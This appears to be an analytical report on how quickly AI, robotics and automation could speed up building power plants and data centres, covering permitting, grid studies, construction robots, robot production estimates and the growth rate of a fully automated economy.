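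Developers already move data centres in this way on a small scale. In August 2025 Tucson's city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre. The developer changed the design to use less water and carried on outside the city limits, and Arizona regulators approved its power contract that December. Countries compete as well. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 22 in the United Arab Emirates and 42 in Germany. One more year of delay would move the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries they rank.

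Governments have also waived rules in emergencies. After Russia cut its gas deliveries in 2022, Germany exempted new liquefied gas terminals from environmental impact assessments. The first opened that December, about seven months after construction began. Yet in the same crisis Germany kept its last three nuclear reactors open for only three and a half more months, until April 2023. The need for energy was equally urgent in both cases, but opposition to nuclear power was long-standing and well organised. Opposition to data centres could become as persistent, especially if voters come to blame AI for lost jobs or higher bills.

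Binder's argument is also weaker for AI data centres today than for the automated economy he describes. A permissive country needs advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. The United States already restricts where these chips can go, and Binder mentions that it also put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for a time, within days of its release. A handful of governments acting together could therefore hold back large AI data centres in most of the world. China would be the hardest to stop, because it makes its own chips, though less advanced ones, and adds far more electricity each year than any other country.

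Restraint by most countries would also delay the others, since they would start from a smaller base. Suppose that the countries willing to build fast have 5% of the world's industrial capacity and can get every input they need. If they double their capacity every year, as Binder expects of a fully automated economy, they will match the world's present capacity in a little over four years. If doubling takes five years, they will need almost 22.

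## What AI can speed up while people do the building

AI tools already help people draft reactor licences, sort public comments and check requests for grid connections. Some save weeks on a single task, but there is no good evidence yet that any has brought a power plant into operation sooner. A developer who gets one approval early often still has to wait for equipment, a power line or a construction crew.

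AI might bring larger gains by directing the people who do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output tenfold. That looks too high on present evidence, but a few-fold increase is plausible.

### When a faster permit saves no time

Suppose a power plant needs 30 months to get permits and grid approvals, 42 months to get its main equipment, and then 18 months of building. The developer applies for the approvals and orders the equipment on the same day. Crews can start once the developer has both, so the project takes 42 + 18 = 60 months.

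The critical path is the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. In this example, it consists of the wait for equipment and then the building work. The approvals arrive a year before the equipment does, so getting them earlier would not finish the project any sooner.

| Change | Approvals (months) | Equipment (months) | Building (months) | Whole project (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
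| None | 30 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Approvals take 3 months | 3 | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Crews build twice as fast | 30 | 42 | 9 | 51 |
| Equipment wait halves | 30 | 21 | 18 | 48 |
| Equipment wait halves and approvals take 3 months | 3 | 21 | 18 | 39 |

Halving the equipment wait saves 12 months rather than 21, because approvals then take longer than the equipment. At that point faster approvals become useful and save another nine months.

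The example assumes that the developer is willing to order equipment before it has permission to build, but many developers are not. St. John reports in *PJM has finally greenlit a lot of new clean power* that Abraham Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, interviewed developers waiting in PJM's queue and found that many had stopped work on permits and equipment orders because they did not know when they would get a connection. If the developer in the example orders only after getting its approvals, the project takes 90 months, and cutting the approvals to 3 months shortens it to 63. Ordering on the first day would save slightly more time without any AI, but the developer could lose its deposit if the approvals never came.

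Faster paperwork should therefore help some projects much more than others. It would do little for a gas plant whose turbine will arrive in 2031. Solar panels are available within months, so a solar farm is more likely to be waiting for its permits or grid connection. Power lines could benefit most, because they take seven to ten years on average and permitting accounts for most of that time, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

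### Drafting licences and environmental reviews

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has tested a Microsoft tool that drafts safety documents for reactors. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, used it to write one chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. The tool searched the project's engineering documents for relevant passages, which AI agents then used to write and review the text. Nuclear safety analysts read the draft and estimated, without timing the work, that starting from it would take about half as long as writing the chapter by hand.

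The draft contained serious errors. It gave the reactor a heat output of 600 MW, although the test facility that would house it can take no more than 20 MW. It also described safety systems from other types of reactor and included bits of conversation between the AI agents. Some of these errors were due to the model, GPT-4o, which was already old. Sinha Roy and colleagues found that newer models did better.

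The Department of Energy (2026) reports a larger time saving with a tool from the start-up Everstar. In one day, the tool turned an existing safety analysis of a generic reactor into 208 pages of material for an NRC licence application, which usually takes a team four to six weeks. The day does not include the expert's check that followed. A full application can also be far longer, and the reactor developer NuScale submitted about 12,000 pages when it first asked the NRC to certify its small reactor design.

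Saving a month of drafting barely changes the start date of a reactor that takes five years to build. To make much difference, AI would have to speed up the engineering analysis behind the documents or the NRC's own review. The department cites a study's forecast that review time could fall by up to 50%. Quick reviews have not yet led to construction at Clinch River or Long Mott. NRC slides list pilot projects on real applications, including a licence renewal for a small reactor at Idaho State University.

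Environmental reviews have a similar gap between the time saved on a task and the time saved overall. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another government research centre, is developing a set of tools, PermitAI, for federal agencies. The biggest time saving is in sorting public comments, where the laboratory's *PermitAI* reports an average of 94% across more than ten real cases. The software splits letters into separate comments and groups them by subject, but officials still have to answer them. Testers also reported gains of around 50% when searching earlier reviews.

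The figures for drafting are much lower. *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2026) describes 102 test tasks taken from real environmental impact statements. Nineteen specialists judged that AI agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. OpenAI, which helped design the test, also reports this estimate.

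If drafting takes six months of a two-year review, cutting drafting time by 15% shortens the review by less than a month. Much of the remaining time goes to field surveys, public comment and disagreements between agencies, which better drafting does little to shorten.

### Grid studies and existing lines

PJM now uses HyperQ, an AI tool made by Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company. PJM's chief strategy officer describes it in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) as a tool for reviewing application documents. For example, it checks developers' proof that they control their sites and flags possible gaps for staff. This is much narrower than the role described when the partnership was announced in April 2025, when Tapestry's general manager, Page Crahan, said AI would manage the "entire energy interconnection queue and process", according to POWER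 Magazine.

HyperQ can process applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, a task that takes a person weeks, according to a Latitude Media article that Google paid for. It is not yet known whether this shortens the full study. The first cycle of PJM's new application process includes 715 projects totaling 201.5 GW. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) says PJM will evaluate HyperQ during this cycle, which ends in 2028.

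Even then, PJM may struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of its new rules. Its spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that comparisons with the past are difficult because the process is completely new. But PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) offers a baseline from an earlier cycle, in which the three rounds of system impact studies averaged 120, 183 and 152 days, or 15 months in total.

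The strongest evidence that software can speed up the calculations comes from MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States. Its engineers spent nearly two years studying one large group of projects. Software from Pearl Street Technologies reproduced the study in ten days with largely similar results, according to a letter from FERC commissioner David Rosner quoted by pv magazine (2025). Repeating a finished study is easier than doing a new one, though, because the inputs no longer change. During a new study, developers withdraw projects and correct their data.

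Others hope for similar savings from AI agents. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *How AI can accelerate energy grid expansion and reduce your bill*, predict that agents could run simulations in parallel and cut grid studies for data centres from months to weeks. Xie is a Harvard professor and sits on PJM's board. Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*, reports that the Texas grid operator is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for grid connections.

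Projects often face more delays after their studies are finished. In August 2026 PJM had 51 GW of projects with signed connection agreements, but permits and supply chains were delaying many of them, and developers had given up on others. St. John reports that 41% of U.S. projects that signed agreements between 2000 and 2022 later withdrew. Utilities are also often late with the grid upgrades. Silverman thinks they put other work first because they cannot earn a regulated profit on upgrades that developers pay for.

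Sending more power through existing lines avoids some of these waits. Heat often limits a line's capacity, because hot wires stretch and sag towards the ground. Utilities have traditionally set the limit by assuming hot weather and little wind. Several now use dynamic line rating, in which sensors and weather forecasts let operators safely send more power on cool or windy days. Most of the gain comes from the sensors and the physical effect of weather on the wires, but AI can improve the forecasts.

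The Federation of American Scientists' *Unlocking AI's Grid Modernization Potential* proposes using AI to find spare capacity and help decide which lines should get higher-capacity wires. Khan suggests using AI to schedule maintenance and spot ageing transformers. Neither gives a figure for the extra capacity this would provide.

### Planning the construction work

Better planning on site could save more time than faster paperwork, because a delay in building almost always delays the whole project. In July 2025 Westinghouse and Google announced a trial in which AI wrote work packages for the AP1000 reactor. These tell a crew what to install, in what order and with which parts. In June 2025 The Nuclear Company, an American start-up that wants to build reactors in series, agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $100 million over five years for a system to track parts, documents and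 progress on site. Both partnerships aim to speed up construction, but neither has completed a reactor.

Research on older planning software suggests a modest gain. Sinha Roy and colleagues cite a finding that digital twins, detailed computer models of a project that engineers keep up to date, reduced schedule delays by about 20%. Because the reduction applies only to the delay, it usually saves much less than 20% of the project's total time. If a plant should take 60 months but is heading for 80, the saving would be four months.

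Badly run sites may have far more to gain. In a 2020 study of nuclear construction costs, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology cited an older survey in which American workers were unproductive for about three quarters of their scheduled hours. They were often waiting for materials, tools, or another crew to clear the area. Halving that lost time would more than double the hours of useful work without anyone working faster.

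### Could AI-directed workers produce ten times as much?

Davidson and Hadshar imagine manual workers carrying phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch the work and advise each person in real time. AI would also redesign how whole factories operate and adjust the plans of large projects as they progressed. Their tenfold estimate in *The industrial explosion*, which they call a rough research note, combines gains from better workers, better-run firms and additional workers.

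**Better workers.** The evidence offered for a twofold gain is that American labourers' wages range from $13 to $26 an hour, and that studies show the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average. The wage range compares the bottom with the top, so it overstates the gap between an average worker and a good one. To double output, AI would have to raise everyone to the level of the very best, or push some people beyond it. Advice can make up for missing knowledge more easily than for missing strength or dexterity.

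Measured gains from AI advice have been smaller. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained about twice as much, while the best gained very little. In a General Electric test, a technician wiring a wind turbine's control box worked 34% more efficiently with instructions displayed in a headset, but this was one person doing one task. Today's AI is much more capable than the assistant in the support study, so these results do not set an upper limit.

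**Better-run firms.** The threefold gain assumes that AI could bring an average firm up to the level of the top ones. The size of the gap between them depends on how economists measure it. Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago found that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes about 1.9 times as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Gaps in output per worker are much larger, partly because some firms have more and better machines. AI advice alone can't close that part of the gap, because the machines still have to be made.

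Nicholas Bloom and colleagues tested the effect of better management by giving free consulting to randomly selected Indian textile plants. The plants introduced practices such as regular maintenance and proper stock records, and their productivity rose 17% in the first year. AI could give much more detailed help than a few consultants, and at any hour, but it would have to do far better than they did to triple output.

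The US has enough people to double its manual workforce. About 21 million of its roughly 160 million employees work in construction and manufacturing, and AI may take over many office jobs, freeing people for manual work. But doubling the workers will not double output unless they also have more machines and materials. In a standard economic model where labour accounts for 60% of production, doubling the workers with the same machines multiplies output by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Factories could do better by adding night shifts to run the same machines for longer.

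Multiplying the gains for workers by the gains for firms also counts some improvements twice. A welder who gets twice as much done because parts arrive on time looks like a better worker, but the gain comes from a better-run site. Top firms tend to hire better workers, too. If output per worker at a top firm is three times the average, and its staff are 1.5 times as productive as average workers would be in the same jobs, everything else about the firm accounts for only a factor of two.

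| Source of gain | *The industrial explosion* | With the overlap removed | Using measured gains so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 2 | 1.15 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 2 | 1.17 |
| More workers | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 2 |

The first two figures in the last column come from the customer support and textile studies, and the third comes from the economic model. These figures are probably too low for much more capable AI, while the first column is right only if every factor is near the top of its range. With a twofold gain, the world would add only a fifth as much electricity supply each year as with a tenfold gain.

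A tenfold increase in output would also not make each power plant ten times quicker to build. Concrete needs time to harden, the metal in a turbine blade has to solidify slowly, and operators have to test a reactor in stages. Most of the extra workers would build other plants at the same time.

### Electricians and other skilled workers

Building power plants and data centres requires electricians, welders, pipefitters and crane operators, who take years to train. The construction of two new reactors at Vogtle employed more than 9,000 people at its peak. The US government wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. If each needed as many workers as a Vogtle reactor, all at the same time, they would employ 45,000 people. St. John reports that gas plants already take five to seven years, partly because developers are competing for the few firms that can build them. In October 2025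 OpenAI estimated that its American construction plans for the next five years would need about a fifth of the country's existing skilled tradespeople.

The United States has about 800,000 electricians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 81,000 openings a year up to 2034, mostly to replace people who retire or change jobs. Doubling the number of electricians in five years would require 160,000 more a year on top of those replacements. The total would be about 230,000 new electricians a year, almost three times the expected openings. In April 2025, Google announced that it would help fund training for 100,000 existing electrical workers and 30,000 new apprentices, partly with AI tools. The new apprentices would meet less than two months of the need.

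An American electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years, most of it spent working under supervision. AI guidance might shorten this. In the customer support study, agents who had used the assistant for two months did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. They kept some of the improvement during software outages, so they had learned something from the assistant. The same ratio would turn a four-year apprenticeship into about 16 months, but the comparison is weak. A support agent can correct a bad answer in the next message, whereas an electrician's mistake can start a fire or kill someone. Many states also require a minimum number of hours of practical experience for an electrician's licence, and AI cannot shorten that unless the states change their rules.

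AI could help get more electrical work done sooner by helping each qualified electrician supervise more people. Suppose a site has ten electricians who each supervise one apprentice, for 20 workers in total. If cameras and step-by-step instructions let each electrician safely supervise three, the site could have 40 workers without waiting for anyone to qualify. New recruits could mount equipment and pull cables while the electricians checked the connections and did the dangerous work. Some states limit the number of apprentices per electrician, so this might also require a change in the law. Manufacturers can also reduce the work on site by wiring and testing large sections of a data centre's power system in a factory, where less experienced workers can repeat the same few tasks.

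## Whether robots could replace the people who build

Robots can already dig, mount solar panels and load parts into factory machines without a person controlling every movement. But each type of robot does only a few jobs, and people still prepare the work, deal with surprises and repair the robots. If AI learned to control robots well enough for most manual work, buyers would want millions of them. Factories could probably make a few million a year by the end of 2030 if that demand arrived by the end of 2027. Researchers disagree much more about when robots could work without any people, but robots could speed up power plant construction long before then.

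### Robots at work in 2026

For years, small machines that did one repetitive job had the most success on building sites, according to *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026). Larger ones are now arriving. The start-up Bedrock Robotics converts ordinary excavators to dig with nobody in the cab. The contractors Sundt and Zachry are using them on infrastructure projects, according to *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026). Investors valued Bedrock at $4.1 billion in October, according to *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding* (Thibault, 2026).

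Solar farms especially suit robots, because crews repeat the same few movements hundreds of thousands of times. In March 2026 the robotics company Maximo finished installing 100 MW of panels at Bellefield, a 1 GW solar complex in California. It started with one robot and ended with four. Each lifted panels weighing 34–45 kilograms into place at more than one a minute, according to PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026). Crews using the robots installed up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. The robots worked alongside skilled union technicians (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

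A small number of these robots could mount a lot of solar panels. Maximo says that one robot mounts 400–500 panels per shift. With 600-watt panels and 250 shifts a year, one robot would mount almost 70 MW a year. American developers were expected to build 43 GW of large solar farms in 2026, so fewer than a thousand robots could have mounted all the panels.

Mounting panels is only part of building a solar farm, however. AES, the power company that developed Maximo, reports that the robot cuts panel installation time by up to 50%. If mounting takes a fifth of the labour on a solar farm (an assumed share), halving it would save a tenth of the total. Other machines would have to drive the posts and lay the cables. Maximo's chief commercial officer, Nick Hegeman, expects contractors to need a different type of robot for each process, and advises them to start with one because each changes how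 the site works. MasTec, a large contractor, plans to use robots from another company, Gritt, on its solar sites (Thibault, 2026, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*).

Car makers are testing humanoid robots in their factories. Two robots from the American company Figure spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they ran for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). They loaded three parts at a time, so they averaged about one load every 150 seconds. The target was 84 seconds, although some of the difference may be time spent waiting for the production line. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives the company's targets for accuracy and human interventions but not the results.

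BMW has since expanded its tests, and in August 2026 one of its logistics executives said the robots were "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Some robots work faster than people at a single task. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes one that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Its maker says the same model completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial at an electronics factory.

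Robots do much worse in unfamiliar places. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure's newer robots completed 56% of household tasks, such as making a bed, in 30 homes they had not seen before. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%, so the recordings made a big difference. But a building site changes every day, and a robot that failed at nearly half its tasks would need constant help.

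### Control, hands and wear

Binder argues that control, rather than hardware, is holding robots back. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and people have also used remote-controlled machines to perform surgery and build underwater structures. If a person can do a job by remote control, the machine's body is good enough for it. Binder also points out that amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

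Remote-controlled work is good evidence that robots could do many jobs without human-like hands. It is weaker evidence that they could do those jobs at a normal pace, because people mostly use remote control where nobody can safely go and slow work is acceptable.

Robots still have difficulty handling soft or irregular objects. The Chinese company Aitu makes a robot that picks up pieces of cloth for sewing, but it works at only 20–30% of human efficiency and needs different hands for different steps, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). Even screws are difficult, which matters because power plants and solar farms contain enormous numbers of bolts. Tan Dapeng, an engineering professor at Zhejiang University of Technology, told the same outlet that a robot has to line up the thread, and that experienced mechanics adjust the angle by hand when a nut is slightly off standard.

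Builders could change the work to suit robots. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on a robot's arm so that it doesn't have to grip them. Many jobs also don't need a humanoid. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", and General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

Durability is a separate problem. At BMW, the forearm failed more often than any other robot part because it packs many moving parts into a small space and gets hot. Dust and reflections can interfere with a robot's cameras, and outdoor machines are also exposed to wind and changing temperatures. Smarter control can make a simple gripper more capable, but joints still wear out and someone has to replace them.

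### How soon a robot would pay for itself

Binder gives the example of a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour. If it worked all 8,760 hours of the year, it would save about $260,000 and pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks.

The price is plausible for a mass-produced machine. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. The other assumptions are more generous, namely that the robot does as much per hour as a person, never stops and costs nothing to run. Such a robot would replace more than four full-time workers, since a full-time job is about 2,000 hours a year.

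Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* puts the price of a humanoid robot at about $100,000 and allows a third of that each year for maintenance. The table uses these figures and relaxes Binder's example one step at a time, with each row keeping the changes from the rows above.

| Change | Saving per year | Time to repay the price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $263,000 | 6 weeks |
| Half as productive as a person | $131,000 | 12 weeks |
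| Works 5,000 hours a year | $75,000 | 21 weeks |
| Repairs cost a third of the price each year | $65,000 | 24 weeks |
| Price rises to $100,000 | $42,000 | 2.4 years |
| Only a quarter as productive as a person | $4,000 | 24 years |

A robot with half a person's productivity is a good investment at $30,000, even with long stops and expensive repairs. At $100,000, it barely pays for itself in the three years that Todd assumes a robot lasts. At a quarter of a person's productivity, roughly what Aitu's robot achieves, a $100,000 robot would wear out long before it paid for itself. Aitu estimates that its own robot would pay for itself in about 18 months.

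Supervision can also cancel the saving. Suppose one technician, also paid $30 an hour, looks after four robots, so each robot costs $7.50 an hour to supervise. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed saves $7.50 an hour in wages, so the owner gains nothing even if the robot is free. How often a person has to step in may therefore matter more than the purchase price.

Robots would get cheaper as more are made. Todd assumes each doubling of production would cut their price by 20%, the same long-run rate as for solar panels, so ten doublings would bring a price of $100,000 down to about $10,000.

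### How many robots could factories make?

A quick payback would attract buyers, but factories would still have to make the robots. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, looks at how fast production is growing now and how fast other industries grew when demand suddenly jumped. It then checks the result against the time it takes to build factories and the supply of parts.

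| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoid robot production is growing fastest, doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. Denain and Rivière don't expect that pace to last, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. They think the trend for four-legged robots is more reliable, because companies already use those for inspection and security.

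Their historical comparisons come mostly from wars. Each figure in the next table is the number by which yearly production was multiplied.

| Industry | Before demand jumped | After |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 |
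| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In the cases considered most comparable, the yearly multiplier on production rose by a factor of 1.4–2.2. If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, the same acceleration would bring production of humanoid robots to 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

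Limits on factories and parts suggest a lower number. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, so manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building factories. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The typical humanoid that Denain and Rivière describe needs six reducers of one type. The world makes about three million of that type a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if humanoid manufacturers bought all of them.

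Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are expanding. Denain and Rivière conclude that 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and that 5–10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck. More complex hands could lower these numbers. The current version of Tesla's robot has about 50 motorised joints in each hand.

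Even the low end would matter for building power plants. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year at half a person's productivity does slightly more work than one full-time worker. One year's production of 1.5 million robots could then do the work of almost 1.9 million people, about 200 times the peak workforce at Vogtle. Most of the robots would go to other industries, but AI companies could outbid many other buyers for them, as they do for turbines.

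Todd reaches a far higher number by assuming that car factories could switch to making robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 1,500 kilograms each. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms. If half of the industry's capacity by weight went into robots, it could make roughly a billion a year. Todd thinks this might take less than five years.

Weight is a poor measure of what is scarce, though. A billion of Denain and Rivière's humanoids would need six billion reducers of the type that limits production, 2,000 times the current output. A reader of Todd's post objected that car plants also depend on whole regions of suppliers, and that each robot would need careful calibration. They thought the expansion would take 20 years. Todd accepts that some part might run short, and calculates that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about 17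 years of yearly doubling.

The two estimates also differ in how much help they assume from AI. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers and workers run the expansion, and leave out robots that build more robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past. Robots could eventually help make reducers and build factories, but only after people had made the first large batches.

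### Could AI keep itself running without people?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, debated a much more demanding goal, AI self-sufficiency, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Cotra calls AI self-sufficient if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. It would have to run the mines, chip factories and power plants it depends on, and repair the robots that work in them.

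Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, with a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Much of Lee's doubt is about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels, seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits slowed them down. He expects it to take 10–20 years to get hundreds of millions of cheap, durable humanoids into use after someone builds one as capable as a person.

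Cotra replied that the brains of today's humanoids are probably a bigger problem than their bodies. If so, better AI would make the existing designs useful, and their production is already growing. She would want to know whether engineers could build a great robotic hand for $100 million or don't know how to build one. She also thinks very capable AI might invent small, partly biological machines instead of relying on humanoids.

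Frequent breakdowns wouldn't necessarily stop robots from replacing builders. If each robot worked 140 hours a week and then needed a four-hour repair that another robot could do, repairs would take up only about 3% of the robots' working time. But at $500 of parts per repair, each robot would need $26,000 of parts a year, almost the price of Binder's whole robot. Lee's objection therefore depends mainly on how much replacement parts cost and whether robots can install them.

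Lee also points to tasks scattered across many places, such as climbing telephone poles, pulling cables through crawl spaces and fixing whatever breaks at a particular mine in Chile. A robot might do 99% of the work at each place, but a person would still have to be there for the rest. He thinks keeping a civilisation going this way would take far more than a few thousand people, and perhaps tens of millions.

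Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over such jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to write essays, answer questions and program together. Robots' progress in unfamiliar homes gives this some support, but the 56% success rate is far below the reliability a remote mine would need.

Lee's last main objection concerns tacit knowledge, the skills and habits that workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories could take decades, because thousands of people know how to keep particular machines working. Older industries rely on such knowledge too. Experienced workers at a chemical plant can tell from a machine's vibration or noise that something is wrong.

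Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and experiments. Lee was not sure that replacing the staff would make a chip factory much more profitable, but he agreed that companies would try to automate the most valuable tasks.

Robots would have one big advantage over human trainees, because once one robot had learned a skill, its maker could copy the software to all the others. They would still learn slowly from experiments that take a long time, such as tests of new turbine blades.

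### Partial automation

Building power plants faster requires much less than making AI self-sufficient. Lee thinks AI could direct people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He expects specialised robots to take over 95–99% of the work in many jobs while people do the rest.

If robots do a share *a* of the labour for each power plant, the same number of people can build 1/(1 − *a*) times as many plants, provided they have the equipment and materials. Robots that did half the work would double the number, and robots that did 90% would raise it tenfold. Binder similarly argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

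Robots could also shorten each project by working at night. A robot that ran all 168 hours of the week at half a person's speed would do 84 hours of human work, compared with 50 for a person on a 50-hour week. If robots did all the building work at that rate, 18 months of construction would take about 11. But if the project first had to wait 42 months for its equipment, the total would fall only from 60 months to 53.

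The arithmetic for partial automation assumes that people can move to whatever work is left. Lee's point about scattered tasks applies here, since someone who used to lift solar panels cannot immediately wire a substation. If electricians do a tenth of the work and robots do all the rest, building twice as many plants still takes twice as many electricians. Until robots can do electrical work, the number of plants would depend on how quickly AI could help apprentices learn and how much of the wiring manufacturers could finish in factories.

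## How fast a fully automated economy could grow

If robots could do all the work, including electricians' work, companies would need only more machines to expand, so growth would depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. Binder calculates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double its output about once a year. Allowing for delays and for what people consume, the doubling time is closer to two years. Most economists don't expect growth anywhere near this fast in the next decade or two, largely because they doubt that automation will go that far so soon.

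### An economy with two industries

Imagine an economy that makes only electricity and machines, including the robots that do the work. A factory with 100 machines uses 20 units of electricity to make 100 new machines a year. It takes five machines to generate each unit of electricity, so the power plants need another 100 machines. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

This economy has 200 machines and makes 100 a year. Twenty of those replace worn-out ones, leaving 80 for expansion, so the growth rate is 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40 a year. If new machines start work at once, the economy doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.40 = 1.7 years. Electricity supply doubles in the same time because half the additional machines go to power plants.

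The 0.40 is the economy's maximum growth rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it. The economy can grow this fast only if people consume nothing and the machines are divided between the factory and power plants in the best proportion. With 180 machines in the factory and only 20 in power plants, there would be enough electricity to make 20 machines a year, which would only replace those that wear out.

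| Change to the example | Machines needed to make 100 a year | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| Factory runs twice as many hours | 150 | 0.57 | 1.2 |
| Power plants need twice as many machines | 300 | 0.23 | 3.0 |
| New machines wait a year before starting work | 200 | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| People take half of the machines meant for expansion | 200 | 0.20 | 3.5 |

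A delay slows growth because the economy has already expanded by the time a new machine starts work, so the machine adds proportionally less.

### From two industries to four hundred

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other. The row for electricity, for example, includes the amount aluminium smelters use. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. Binder reports that the projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. This is encouraging, but the American economy changed far less in those five years than it would under full automation.

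Companion tables list the buildings and equipment, or capital, that each industry holds. In an economy that reinvests everything, each good has to satisfy this condition:

output = inputs to other production + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital

In symbols, *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*, where *x* lists the output of every industry and *g* is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the inputs an industry uses up, *D* the capital it must replace each year, and *B* the capital it holds. The maximum growth rate is the value of *g* at which one mix of outputs satisfies this equation for every good. In the small example, the line for machines is 100 = 0 + 20 + 0.40 × 200.

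*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) sets out Binder's calculation in full. It uses American tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, and adds two industries to replace human labour, leaving all other technology unchanged. One makes $30,000 robots that each do the work of about four full-time employees by running day and night. The other runs data centres, where each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, and does the mental work of about 130 workers. The figure of 130 is very uncertain, because plausible estimates of the computing needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of 10,000.

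| How plants run | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (months) | Growth rate if robots and computing cost ten times as much | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they do today | 0.56 | 15 | 0.33 | 25 |
| At full capacity within today's shifts | 0.72 | 12 | 0.42 | 20 |
| Day and night, with stops for maintenance | 0.79 | 10.5 | 0.46 | 18 |
| Every hour of the year | 1.26 | 7 | 0.69 | 12 |

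A continuously compounded annual growth rate of 0.79 multiplies output by 2.2 over a year. Running plants day and night matters so much because it gets more output from the same equipment.

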